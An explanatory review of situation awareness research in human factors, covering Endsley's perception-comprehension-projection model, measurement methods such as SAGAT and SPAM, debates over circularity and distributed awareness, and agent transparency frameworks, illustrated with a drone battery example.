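# Situation awareness in two-way communication between people and autonomous systems: perception, comprehension and projection

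## What situation awareness is and how it is measured

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of the facts around them that bear on their task, what those facts mean, and what will probably happen next. Pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons, power-plant operators and drivers all depend on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have spent about forty years trying to define SA, measure it and design displays that support it.

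Much of that work assumed a machine that did what its operator told it. More and more machines now choose their own actions towards a goal. For example, a drone replans its route around bad weather, and a software assistant decides which of a dozen steps to take first. Such a machine, whether robot, vehicle or program, is an agent. A person who works with an agent needs to know what it is doing and why, and the agent needs information about what the person wants and what the person can see that its sensors cannot detect. Each can get some of this information by observing the other, but they have to send each other the rest in messages. What those messages should contain depends on what situation awareness involves.

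AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" in a different sense, to mean a language model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

### Endsley's three levels

Military aviators recognised the importance of situation awareness (SA) as early as the First World War, but a usable definition took much longer. When researchers met in Orlando in 1993 for a conference on the subject, there were many competing definitions. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, collected several of them in the opening chapter of the proceedings, Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994). Some researchers treated SA as a trainable skill, others as a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission, and one called it a "sixth sense".

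The definition of situation awareness (SA) that outlasted the others came from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. She published it in a proceedings volume in 1988 and developed it in a chapter of the same volume and in journal papers in 1995. She defined SA as perceiving the "elements" of one's surroundings "within a volume of time and space", understanding what they mean, and projecting what state they will soon be in. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's survey of research needs, still opens its chapter on SA with her definition. Endsley deliberately left "elements" unspecified. A fighter pilot and a factory-line operator both need SA, but they need different facts, so someone has to work out the list for each job.

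A driver is heading straight on through a junction with traffic lights, in the rain, at 50 kilometres an hour. Level 1 SA is perception, here of separate facts: the light is green and has been since it came into view, an oncoming van is waiting in the middle of the junction with its front wheels turned, a cyclist ahead has just looked over her shoulder, and the road is wet.

Level 2, comprehension, is understanding what those facts mean given the driver's goals. The light has been green for so long that it will probably change soon. The van's driver intends to turn across the car's path and is looking for a gap. The car will need more room to stop than it would on a dry day. A pedestrian at the kerb could see the same light and van and correctly interpret them differently.

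Level 3 is projection. The driver predicts that the light will change before the car reaches the line, that the van will go as soon as it changes, and that the cyclist will move out towards the middle of the lane. This gives the driver two or three seconds to lift off the accelerator. Endsley's example is a fighter pilot who recognises that an enemy aircraft is on the offensive, projects how it is likely to attack, and so gains time to choose a response.

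The levels are numbered in this order because each depends on the one before it. The driver cannot project the van's turn without understanding what its turned wheels mean, and cannot understand that without having seen the van. A gap at Level 1 therefore causes gaps at Levels 2 and 3. But a novice may perceive everything that an expert perceives and still fall far short of putting it together, as Endsley notes in her chapter in Gilson and colleagues.

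It would be a mistake to read the levels as a fixed sequence in time. People also work from their goals down to the data. A driver who expects the light to change looks at it again, so a projection prompts a fresh perception; a driver who intends to turn right checks for cyclists on the right, where one going straight on may not look at all. Sometimes the data win, as when a siren makes the driver drop the plan of crossing the junction altogether. (Some critics hold that even with this allowance the three levels cut up what is really one continuous process.)

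SA builds up over time, because a driver can see a van's position in one glance but needs a second glance to judge its speed. The "volume of time and space" in the definition also changes size with the task. The driver's zone of interest may extend a kilometre ahead on an empty motorway, but only a few dozen metres in every direction at the junction.

### Attention, memory and mental models

To explain how people reach this state, Endsley drew on general research into perception and memory. The senses first register simple properties, such as movement, colour and nearness, across the whole scene at once. Whatever stands out then draws focused attention, and the person perceives it as a van or a cyclist. Focused attention is limited, which is a major constraint on SA. Endsley cites a 1989 study by Fracker, a US Air Force researcher, who found that pilots divided their limited attention among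 elements according to how much each contributed to the task. Improving SA of some elements can therefore reduce SA of others. Each additional message from a machine also takes attention away from other things while the person reads it.

People hold and combine what they perceive in working memory, which has a small capacity. A learner driver has to work through much of Level 2 and Level 3 there, keeping the light, the van and the speedometer in mind while reasoning about all three. An experienced driver recognises the pattern from long-term memory. Long-term memory also guides the eyes, so people perceive information faster when they know in advance where it will appear, or what shape or colour it will have. The risk is that they also interpret what they see according to what they expected.

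For situation awareness, the most important content of long-term memory is the mental model, a lasting understanding of how some system works. A driver's mental model covers how traffic lights cycle, what turning drivers tend to do and how brakes behave in the wet. The driver's situation model is their picture of the junction in front of them at a given moment. The National Academies committee makes the same distinction, describing a situation model that needs constant updating within a more static and general mental model.

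People can perceive a situation accurately and still wrongly predict what will happen next. For example, a driver may not know that a junction has a filter arrow that gives turning traffic its own green light. The driver can perceive every visible fact correctly and still wrongly expect a turning van to wait. Similarly, somebody may read each number on an agent's display accurately but misjudge what the agent will do next because they misunderstand how it works.

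### Why SA is separate from decisions and results

In Endsley's model, SA informs decisions, decisions lead to actions, and the results change the situation. She separates these stages because they fail for different reasons and need different remedies. Her example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The crew had confusing identification signals and lacked correct information about the aircraft's changes of altitude, and they mistook it for an attacker. Drawing on reports of the accident, Endsley argues that the error was in the crew's understanding of the situation rather than in their decision rule, which was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. If she is right, more practice at choosing between options would have helped them little.

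Studies of how experts decide support this argument. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, found that they rarely compared options. They usually concentrated on classifying the fire, and a suitable action came to mind as they did so. When people decide this way, the quality of a decision depends mostly on how well they understand the situation.

Task performance is a poor guide to SA. A driver who never noticed a van may cross the junction safely because the van happened to wait, and a driver who saw everything may brake too late. On average, SA and task performance are only moderately correlated, according to *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies.

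Hitchcock also argued in the 1994 proceedings that a faulty picture of the situation causes far more trouble than a missing one. Controllers sometimes describe a loss of awareness as having "lost the bubble", but he doubted that people in such accidents were ever without some concept of the world around them. A person with a faulty picture has no particular reason to ask for help, as someone with no picture might. This matters a good deal for how researchers measure SA.

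### Supervising a machine that acts by itself

Endsley argued in Gilson and colleagues that people still need SA when a system is automated, because somebody has to oversee it. People who no longer work actively with the information are less likely to maintain SA, and they then have trouble monitoring the process and taking over from the automation. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

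If the driver from the junction is in a car that steers and keeps its distance by itself, the view of the road is the same, but the driver no longer has to judge the gap to the car in front many times a minute. Those judgements kept the driver's picture of the traffic current. Long stretches without a fault also make it easy to stop checking, which is complacency if a check was needed. When the car hands back control at the junction, the driver has to find the van, the light and the cyclist, work out what they mean, and act, all in the few seconds that an attentive driver would have spent only on acting. Better automation makes these moments rarer, so the driver gets less practice at them.

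The automation adds a second problem, because it is now part of the situation. The driver has to know whether the steering system is on, whether it has detected the van, and whether it will brake or leave the braking to the driver. All three levels apply to the machine as they do to the road:

- At Level 1 the driver perceives the agent's mode, speed and settings.
- At Level 2 the driver understands what the agent is trying to do, and whether it can cope with the present conditions.
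- At Level 3 the driver anticipates its next action, and the point at which it will need help.

Pilots can't see the automation's state through the windscreen, and those flying automated airliners met this difficulty early. "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", a chapter by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in the 1994 proceedings, examines errors over the modes of cockpit automation.

People who share work flexibly with an autonomous system have more to keep track of. If a machine always does the same job, the person learns who does what once, as part of their mental model. If responsibility for a task can pass back and forth during the work, the National Academies committee points out, people must actively keep track of current goals, assignments, plans and modes as part of their SA. The committee adds that people and AI systems take in the world through very different sensors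 and interpret it through what are likely to be quite different models, so their pictures can diverge in many ways. The pair needs shared SA, the degree to which teammates hold the same SA on the matters that both need, but they don't need to know all the same things. For example, the driver and the steering system must agree on who will brake for the van, but the driver doesn't need the raw radar readings.

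### Three ways to measure it

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Some take physical measurements. An eye tracker, for instance, shows where a person looks but not how they interpret what they see, so it measures Level 1 (perception) at best. Others rely on trained observers, who can judge only what shows in behaviour. The most direct measures of what a person knows are self-ratings and questions with right and wrong answers.

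Self-rating is the cheapest. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed with aircrew. After a task, people rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The score combines the three:

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

A pilot on a quiet flight might rate understanding at 5 out of 7, demand at 2 and supply at 5, which gives a SART score of 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. In a storm, the same pilot might again rate understanding and supply at 5 but demand at 6, which lowers the score to 4. The score halves even though the pilot reports understanding the situation just as well, because the SART formula combines SA with workload.

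The more serious weakness of self-ratings is that people cannot report what they do not know they missed. The driver who never saw the van will still give a confident rating, and will be even more confident after crossing safely. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reports that most studies comparing SART self-ratings with question-based scores found no significant correlation. Self-ratings are better evidence of how confident or busy people felt than of how aware they were.

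Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests people against the facts. It needs a simulator, and it runs as follows:

1. The researchers analyse the job and list what a person must perceive, understand and project to do it. They turn the list into questions.
2. A participant performs the task in the simulator in the normal way.
3. At a moment that the participant cannot predict, the simulation freezes and the displays go blank.
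4. The participant answers a set of questions from memory. The simulation then resumes, and the researchers repeat the freeze at other moments.
5. The researchers mark each answer against what was true in the simulation at that instant, or against the judgement of experts who had full knowledge of it, and compare the scores between, say, an old display and a new one.

For the driver at the junction, a Level 1 question could be "Where is each of the other vehicles?", with a blank map to fill in. At Level 2 the researchers might ask "Which of these vehicles intends to cross your path?" and at Level 3 "Will the light still be green when you reach the line?" Because each level has its own questions, an experiment can show that a display explaining an agent's reasons improves comprehension but does not change perception, which a single overall score would not reveal.

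SAGAT covers only what the researchers thought to ask, and its questions require a long task analysis to write and seldom transfer to another job. It also counts a fact as missing if the participant had not memorised it but knew exactly where on the display to find it. Hitchcock worried about checking people's pictures of a situation against the experimenter's, because the experimenter's measures may not be the only valid ones. For example, an aircraft has one altitude above the ground and another above sea level, so two people can give different figures and both be right.

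Stopping a task to measure situation awareness may change how people do the task. Endsley tested this in two studies of the technique's validity and intrusiveness, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), and concluded that the interruptions did not disrupt normal behaviour.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks one question at a time while the task keeps running and the displays stay on. Participants can put off a question until a convenient moment, and the researcher records how long each answer takes and whether it is right. People answer fastest when they have the fact in mind, more slowly when they know where to look for it, and slowest when they have lost track. SPAM thus gives credit for knowing where to find information, which SAGAT does not. However, answering questions adds to the participant's workload, and because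 participants can wait for a quiet moment, SPAM may miss the busy periods when SA is most likely to fail.

### How SAGAT and SPAM compare

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled the studies that used SAGAT or SPAM. She mainly compared their sensitivity, the share of studies in which the measure detected a difference in SA that theory predicted, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies. Its sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that used it as she intended, with freezes during the scenario, separate analysis by level or by question, and enough participants. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

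Of the 15 studies she reviewed that checked whether SPAM disturbed people, six found that it harmed performance or raised workload. None of the 11 that checked SAGAT found such harm. SPAM scores tended to vary with workload, which suggests that they partly measure how busy somebody is. SAGAT scores showed no link with working memory, which is evidence against the suspicion that they merely measure how good somebody's memory is.

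These results favour SAGAT, but the headline figures overstate its advantage. Endsley invented SAGAT and set the conditions for its proper use, so 85.5% is the safer figure to compare with SPAM's 64%. Her test also cannot distinguish an insensitive measure from a wrong prediction. If a new display had no effect on SA, a measure that correctly found no difference would count as having failed. The checks for side effects draw on about two dozen studies. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability (whether it gives consistent scores) is limited and mixed.

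*Measuring Situation Awareness* nonetheless suggests SAGAT as current best practice, with the other tools for settings where SAGAT is unsuitable. On a working hospital ward, for example, researchers cannot pause patient care to ask SAGAT's questions, so they mostly use observers' ratings instead, even though observers tend to agree with one another less about SA than about other skills such as teamwork.

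## The argument that status reports are not enough, and its critics

A driver and a steering system can interpret the same junction differently, so a designer has to decide what information each should send the other to keep their interpretations from diverging. Mica Endsley argued in 2015 that status information alone is not enough. This information, such as mode, speed, position, fuel and the task in progress, is an obvious choice because most machines already produce it.

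### The argument in *Autonomous Horizons*

As chief scientist of the US Air Force, Endsley made the argument in *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), an advisory report on how autonomous systems might work alongside airmen over the following decades. She did not expect such systems to handle every situation, so control of a task, or of a whole aircraft, would have to pass back and forth between the person and the system as conditions changed. She called this flexible autonomy. Whoever takes over a half-finished task has to know its current state, and there may be no time to explain from the beginning.

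In outline, her argument runs as follows:

1. A person and an agent take in different information. The agent has its sensors and data links, while the person has displays, eyes and ears, and whatever colleagues have passed on.
2. They interpret information with different models. The agent's computer model is unlikely to match the person's mental model, and the two may be pursuing different goals.
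3. Even the same data can therefore lead them to different assessments of what is happening and what will happen next.
4. Each acts on its own assessment, so their actions fit together only if the assessments agree on the matters that concern both.
5. They must therefore exchange their interpretations and projections as well as their data, and they must do so in both directions.

Research on human teams supports the third step. Endsley points out that people in the same room looking at the same displays can still fail to reach shared SA because their goals and mental models differ. Those differences are greater at the start between a person and a machine. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) make a similar point about military command in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*. In that setting, people and machines may attend to different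 parts of the information or interpret the same part differently.

The exchange that Endsley recommends follows her three levels. Each side passes on the data it is working from, what it takes those data to mean for the goals, and what it expects to happen. (The US Air Force report also lists particular items to exchange at each level.) She names four matters on which the two must stay aligned:

- Goals, which can change in the middle of a task. If a pilot decides to break off a landing and go round again while the autopilot is still trying to land, each may be doing its job perfectly well and the aircraft is in danger.
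- The allocation of functions, meaning who is doing what at the moment, and how capable each is of doing it.
- Decisions, including plans and strategies, because a choice that one side makes about its own work can upset the other's.
- Tasks. Each side needs to follow what the other has done and how well it is working.

A status display can cover some of this, such as who is flying the aircraft and how many of the planned steps are complete, because these are current facts. It does not cover whether those steps are bringing the goal closer, which is a judgement, or the plan itself, which concerns things that have not happened yet.

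Endsley adds that, for each side to predict the other, the agent needs some model of how the person sees the situation so that it can estimate what a piece of information will mean to them. The person needs the same understanding of the agent.

### A drone with 38% of its battery left

Suppose that a drone is carrying samples back to a laboratory. It sends its operator two figures: the battery is at 38%, and there are 9 km to go. The operator's rule is to land with at least 10% in reserve. Whether the flight will meet the rule depends on how much charge the drone uses for each kilometre:

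charge on landing = charge now − (use per km × distance)

| Flight | Use per km | Distance | Charge used | Charge on landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the laboratory, still air | 3% | 9 km | 27% | 11% |
| To the laboratory, headwind | 3.5% | 9 km | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| To another site, same headwind | 3.5% | 5 km | 17.5% | 20.5% |

The drone sends the same status message in both cases, even though it lands just above its reserve in still air and falls well below it in the headwind.

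The limit is also close to the still-air figure. The drone can use 28% before it reaches the reserve, which is about 3.1% a kilometre over 9 kilometres. A rise of about 4% in consumption is therefore enough to break the rule.

Suppose the operator is standing in a sheltered valley and assumes still air, while the drone's software has measured the higher rate of use. Both have the same two figures from the status message, but the operator would think the flight is safe when the software's measurement shows it is not. A fuller message would add that the drone is using 3.5% a kilometre because of a headwind, and so cannot reach the laboratory with its reserve intact (Level 2). It would also give the expected charge on landing, 6.5% (Level 3).

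With that message, the operator can suggest landing on a farm track that is 5 km from the drone and not on its map. If the headwind drains the battery as much on the way there, the drone will land with 20.5% charge. The drone could forecast the problem but had no landing site that would solve it, and without the forecast the operator had no reason to mention the track. If messages had travelled in only one direction, the drone would have carried on into its reserve.

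Goals also matter. If a patient's treatment depends on the samples, the operator may prefer to use the reserve and fly on. The drone's software cannot take the patient's need into account unless she enters it.

### How far a trained operator can get with status alone

The example makes Endsley's argument look stronger than it is, because it gives the operator only one message. In practice she would see many. If the drone had 45% left at 11 km and 38% at 9 km, it used 3.5% per kilometre, and she can work out how much will be left at landing as well as the drone can. In still air the earlier reading would have been 44%, so two status messages are enough to reveal the headwind. An operator who has flown the route many times might notice it without calculating.

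So people can work out what a machine's status means and predict from it what will happen next, but only if they have an accurate mental model of the machine, they have time to use that model, and the future resembles the recent past.

The agent's own plans are the clearest case. Suppose the air is still, but the drone's software has decided to fly round a storm, making the route 11 km instead of 9. The drone will use 33% of its charge and land with 5%. The operator could not have predicted this from the drone's past consumption, because the extra distance exists only in the plan. She could learn of the detour by watching the drone turn, but by then it would have less charge left for an alternative.

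Operators' mental models are also less accurate than one would hope. According to the US Air Force report, even highly trained pilots do not fully understand all the modes of their automated navigation and guidance systems. Software that learns from experience makes this worse, since its behaviour can change after the operator has finished training. An operator supervising ten drones has little time to work out what their status reports imply, and one who has had an hour without trouble may not think to try.

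Distinguishing between ideal, attainable and actual SA helps to sort out these failures. Charles Billings of Ohio State University used this distinction, which he credited to Richard Pew, in his opening commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Ideal SA would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable SA is what a perfect observer could have, given all the information available, and actual SA is what somebody has at a given moment. Billings argued that if experts regularly fall short of attainable SA, either the system presents its information badly or nobody has taught them how to interpret it. If attainable SA falls too far short of the ideal, the operator does not have the information in any usable form, and training will not supply it.

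The headwind is a problem of the first kind, at least for an operator who receives several readings. Better training or a line of software that does the division for her might solve it. The detour is a problem of the second kind, so the drone has to disclose its plan. Endsley's conclusion is therefore stronger for intentions and plans than for interpretations that a competent person could work out from the data.

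Sending interpretations also has drawbacks, and the evidence comes from the same US Air Force report. In a chapter on decision aids, Endsley notes that people combine a system's assessment with their own, so a faulty assessment makes them more likely to err than no assessment would. Their decisions can also take longer, because the advice is one more thing to consider. If the drone's wind estimate is wrong and the operator receives only "6.5% on landing", she may divert a drone that was in no difficulty. If she also receives the rate of use, she might notice that it is implausible. This is a good reason to read Endsley's conclusion literally, as a call for interpretations and projections in addition to the data, because without the data the operator would have nothing to check them against.

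Sometimes there is no time for a person and an autonomous system to exchange assessments. The report describes a system on F-16 fighters that monitors for an imminent collision with the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, and returns control to the pilot once the wings are level. Endsley accepts that an agent may have to act by itself in such cases, provided that its behaviour is clearly displayed and the pilot can override it.

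### The charge of circularity

Some critics object to using SA to explain what people do. If they are right, the case for two-way communication rests on a concept that cannot support it.

The American psychologist John Flach raised the objection early, in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995). He accepted that SA describes something real, and thought it useful for drawing attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters, but he objected to treating it as a cause. If a crew flies a sound aircraft into a hill, it is circular to explain the crash by their loss of SA when the crash is also the evidence that they lost it. Such an explanation doesn't help anybody prevent the next accident. Flach called SA, taken as a causal explanation, a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". Billings agreed that nobody should use it to explain human error.

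Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the charge to other popular terms in the field, including complacency. They called such concepts folk models, a phrase they took from the philosopher Stephen Stich. According to the summary in Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), *Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?*, they objected that these common-sense accounts of error do not usefully explain how a failure came about. In 2015 Dekker added a moral objection, associating SA with a culture that blames individuals and ignores deficiencies in the systems they work with.

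This affects Endsley's fourth premise, that coordinated action depends on shared assessments. Suppose a drone and its operator fail to coordinate, and an investigator concludes that they lacked shared SA. If the only evidence for this is the failure itself, the premise is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. The advice to exchange all three levels of SA would then be untestable as well.

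In 2015, Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that her critics had largely misread her model, for example by treating the three levels as a fixed sequence. In a separate rejoinder to Dekker that year, which Carsten and Vanderhaegen describe as spirited, she defended SA as a distinct, theory-based construct that helps designers find what is wrong with a system. She also rejected the suggestion that using the term means blaming the operator.

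Endsley's best evidence against circularity is that researchers can measure SA without knowing how the task turned out, as they do with SAGAT. The National Academies committee cites 47 studies she collected in which SA predicted performance. That count doesn't show how many studies found nothing, and a correlation does not establish that better SA caused the better performance. Even so, scores measured independently of the outcome can fail to predict performance, which would be impossible if the concept were circular.

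The reply works for laboratory studies, where researchers can pause a simulation to question the crew, but much less well for accident investigations, where no one took such measurements. An investigator who infers the crew's SA from the crash is still using the circular reasoning that Flach described, unless recordings or other evidence show what the crew believed.

On blame, *Autonomous Horizons* bears Endsley out. The causes she gives there for the out-of-the-loop problem, such as interfaces that leave out needed information, all concern the design of the system and the job. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also took her side on the misreadings, and supported her separation of SA from decision and action. (He singled out Level 3 as both important and difficult.)

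The critics' objection still has a practical consequence for message designers, who need to specify what information the operator must receive. Requiring her to "have SA of the drone" is too vague, but if the requirement names the drone's rate of use and its planned route, a researcher can remove either item and see whether the operator's decisions get worse. Sarter and Woods thought it "futile to try to determine the most important contents of situation awareness", because what any item means depends on its context. Their point supports Endsley in one respect, since 38% has no fixed meaning either. It also counts against using a single list of things to communicate in every situation.

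Flach's later commentary on Endsley, *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), suggests another way of designing the exchange. He treats the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands, and objects to theories that separate the mind from the situation. On this view, a display should make the situation's demands visible. For example, a map could show a ring around the drone marking how far it can fly before it starts using its reserve. In still air the ring has a radius of 9.3 km, just enough to include the laboratory, but the headwind shrinks it to 8 km and leaves the laboratory outside. The operator can see what the battery level means without having to read an explanation.

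### Compatible awareness instead of shared awareness

The other main criticism accepts the concept of SA but places it in the whole system of people and equipment rather than in the individual's head. Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed this theory in 2006 and called it distributed SA. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* how it differs from Endsley's account. Each member of a system has its own subtasks, so each needs its own view of the situation. These views have to be compatible but need not be the same. Members exchange "transactive" SA, the part of one member's information that another can interpret and use. The system's awareness emerges from these exchanges, and no single member has all of it.

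In air traffic control, for example, a controller uses an aircraft's altitude to keep it apart from other aircraft, while the pilot thinks about the same altitude in terms of fuel, terrain and the approach ahead. Making them see it the same way would help neither, and it would take up radio time that both need.

Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Stanton used the theory to answer Dekker. They accepted much of his attack on the individual version of SA, but argued in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) that systems, rather than people, lose SA, so the remedy was to look at the system. If the drone's operator did not know about the headwind, they would attribute the loss to the system, because the drone's software held the figure she needed and did not send it to her. An investigator would then know to repair the communication between them.

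In her 2015 *Misconceptions* paper, Endsley compared several newer models, including distributed SA, with her own. Her main answer is that she never asked for identical awareness. In *Autonomous Horizons*, as in her earlier work, shared SA covers only what both sides need to know, which she calls shared requirements. Outside that overlap, the pilot's and the controller's awareness can differ as much as their jobs require. The National Academies committee distinguishes shared SA from team SA, Endsley's term for the degree to which every member has the SA that their own responsibilities demand.

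That answer refutes the crude version of the objection, and the two theories are closer than the dispute suggests. They still disagree about where awareness is. For Stanton and colleagues, a drone's software and even a display can be part of the system's SA. For Endsley, information in a computer does not help the team until it reaches whoever needs it. The National Academies committee agrees with her on this point, stating that it is not enough for some members to have information if the one who needs it does not know it. Since Salmon and colleagues would also want to repair the missing message, the drone's design depends little on which theory is right.

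The theories lead to different messages. A designer who follows distributed SA would have the drone send only what the operator can act on, perhaps "need a landing site within 8 km", and keep the wind estimate and the arithmetic on board. The operator would reply with a location and need not explain how she knows about the farm track. This saves time and attention, which matters a lot if she has ten drones. A designer who follows Endsley would treat the battery's state, the expected charge on landing and the purpose of the flight as shared requirements, and check that both sides agree on them.

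The short message is probably better while everything works. It is worse when the agent has made a mistake, because the operator has the conclusion without the reasons and cannot question it. A display could show the request first and give the reasons if the operator asks, but she would still have to suspect a problem before asking.

Researchers also need to define in advance what makes two views compatible. If the operator believes that the drone is monitoring the wind, and the drone's software is designed to leave that to the operator, their views of the flight may appear to fit together until the battery runs down. Without a prior definition, researchers will call views compatible when the work goes well and incompatible when it does not, which is the same circular reasoning that Flach described.

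Gao and colleagues think that distributed SA suits teams of people and AI systems better than the individual theories do, because the work is complex and changes quickly. Their proposal combines the two approaches. In it, each person and each agent has a mental model that guides where they look, and they correct the model with what they find. The team as a whole has a similar cycle. This means a single exchange of assessments before the flight will not be enough, since each new observation can make it out of date. The proposal is theoretical, and experiments would have to show whether teams built on it do any better. Stanton and colleagues themselves take a conciliatory line in their review *State-of-Science*, which recommends choosing the model of SA to suit the problem.

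Humr and colleagues are more pessimistic than any of these writers, concluding that intelligent machines cannot develop shared SA with people at all. They argue that machines lack a range of responses to match the variety of situations they face, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback signal that works as pain and pleasure do. This conceptual argument sets a high standard for sharing, which the drone does not have to meet to be useful. To compare the laboratory with the farm track, its software only has to calculate the charge on landing for each, a very modest kind of reasoning about alternatives. The argument is stronger when the operator would need the drone to understand why the samples matter.

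Endsley's conclusion assumes, however, that the agent has interpretations and projections to send. The National Academies committee observed in 2022 that AI systems based on machine learning generally did only simple parts of a task, such as sorting images into categories. It said they would need richer situation models and an understanding of cause and effect before they could project what comes next. An image classifier, for example, can report a label and a confidence score but not a forecast of the mission.

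The committee accepted Endsley's case for shared SA between people and AI systems, but said more research was needed on how much of it such teams require. It expected the answer to depend on the task and on whether responsibilities stay fixed or change. It also left open whether an agent performs better when it is aware of its operator's state.

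## What an agent should tell a person

A drone's software holds far more information than its operator could read in flight, from motor temperatures to the routes it calculated and rejected, so a designer who wants to show more than the drone's status has to choose what to add. The best-known guide is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They defined transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

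### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues drew on Endsley's three levels of SA and two other bodies of work, one of which was the belief-desire-intention account of agents that Rao and Georgeff published in 1995. In that account, beliefs are the information the software holds about the world, desires are the outcomes it pursues, and intentions are the plans it has adopted.

The other was John Lee's work on trust in automation. Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust in a machine depends on its purpose (what its designers meant it for), its process (whether its way of working suits the task) and its performance (how reliable it is, and under what conditions). For example, an operator might know that a ground robot is unreliable on certain terrain but marks threats accurately. Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the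 operator.

The SAT model sorts what an agent can disclose into three levels, shown here for the drone flying into a headwind with samples for the laboratory:

- SAT 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. The drone has 38% of its charge and 9 km to go, and it plans to fly straight to the laboratory.
- SAT 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, with the constraints and opportunities that the agent took into account. The direct route is the shortest, a headwind has raised consumption to 3.5% a kilometre, and the operator's rule calls for a 10% reserve.
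- SAT 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is. The drone will probably land with 6.5%. If its consumption could be anywhere from 3.3% to 3.7% a kilometre, the landing charge could be anywhere from 8.3% down to 4.7%.

SAT 1 includes the agent's plan, such as the drone's detour round a storm, as well as its status. A study that compares SAT 1 with a fuller display therefore usually does not test Endsley's claim that status alone is too little, because its baseline display already shows the agent's goal or plan.

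### Levels that do not build on one another

Endsley's levels depend on each other, whereas the levels of SAT are separate kinds of disclosure. The shared numbering makes this difference easy to miss. Chen and colleagues call the SAT levels "simply different aspects" of transparency, and the later *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes them as independent. The drone can send the landing charge without mentioning the wind, and vice versa.

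A designer can therefore leave a level out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (SAT 1) and its expected result (SAT 3). A message such as "Diverting to the site 5 km away, 20.5% on landing" would let her approve the change at once. But her own SA would still have a gap at Level 2, because she would have no way to judge the drone's forecast.

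Information disclosed at one level can also improve a person's SA at another. Knowing why the drone is slowing down can help an operator predict its next move, and a forecast can make its reasons clearer. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment with a simulated robot in which adding projections improved people's comprehension of the robot's reasoning.

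It is hard to tell from the Army's own studies whether SAT 1 and SAT 3 are enough in an emergency. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes experiments on a planning agent and on a robot that accompanies soldiers. Both series of experiments added the levels in order, so neither tested a display with SAT 1 and SAT 3 but not SAT 2.

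### Where uncertainty belongs

The model puts uncertainty at SAT 3 because a projection depends on many things that nobody can know precisely. For example, the wind may drop or strengthen before the drone arrives.

But the present can be uncertain too. The National Academies committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty arises at every level of SA. The drone's battery gauge may be inaccurate, which is uncertainty about the data. The software may have mistaken a failing motor for a headwind, which is uncertainty about what the data mean. Even if the gauge and the software's diagnosis are both right, the forecast may be wrong, and the operator may still doubt that diverting the drone will get the samples treated in time.

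These doubts call for different actions. If the gauge is suspect, the operator can ask for a second reading, but that won't show what the wind will do in ten minutes. So it seems better for the agent to attach each doubt to the item it concerns than to give one overall confidence figure with the forecast. In later experiments, the Army researchers moved partly towards this by separating uncertainty from the rest of SAT 3. One display marked doubtful objects on the map as well as doubtful predictions.

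### What other frameworks add

Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force researcher, proposed a broader model of transparency in 2013. It covers a robot's purpose, its current task, the analysis behind its decisions, and conditions in its surroundings that could affect its work. It also covers how the person and the machine divide the work, and the person's state, such as fatigue. Lyons and Havig reviewed the model the following year and proposed ways for interfaces to build shared awareness and shared intent.

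The division of labour has no obvious place in the original SAT model. A steering system could show the driver that it has detected the van at the junction, that it considers the van a hazard, and that it expects a near miss, which would cover all three SAT levels. The driver could still not know whether the system or the driver is supposed to brake. (Chen's group later extended SAT to cover teamwork and two-way exchange.)

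Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, start from the questions that a person has about a system. Level 1 of their framework answers "what" questions about the system's inputs, outputs and decisions, Level 2 answers "why", and Level 3 answers "what if". The framework also applies to software that makes no plans at all, such as an image classifier. Its levels resemble SAT's, but several items change places:

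| Item | SAT model | Sanneman and Shah |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | SAT 1 | Level 2, because it explains the action |
| The agent's beliefs about its surroundings | SAT 2, as part of its reasoning | Level 1, as an input |
| A plan that the agent is now carrying out | SAT 1 | Level 3, because it shows what comes next |
| The expected outcome | SAT 3 | Level 3 |
| What the agent would do in other conditions | No separate place | Level 3 |

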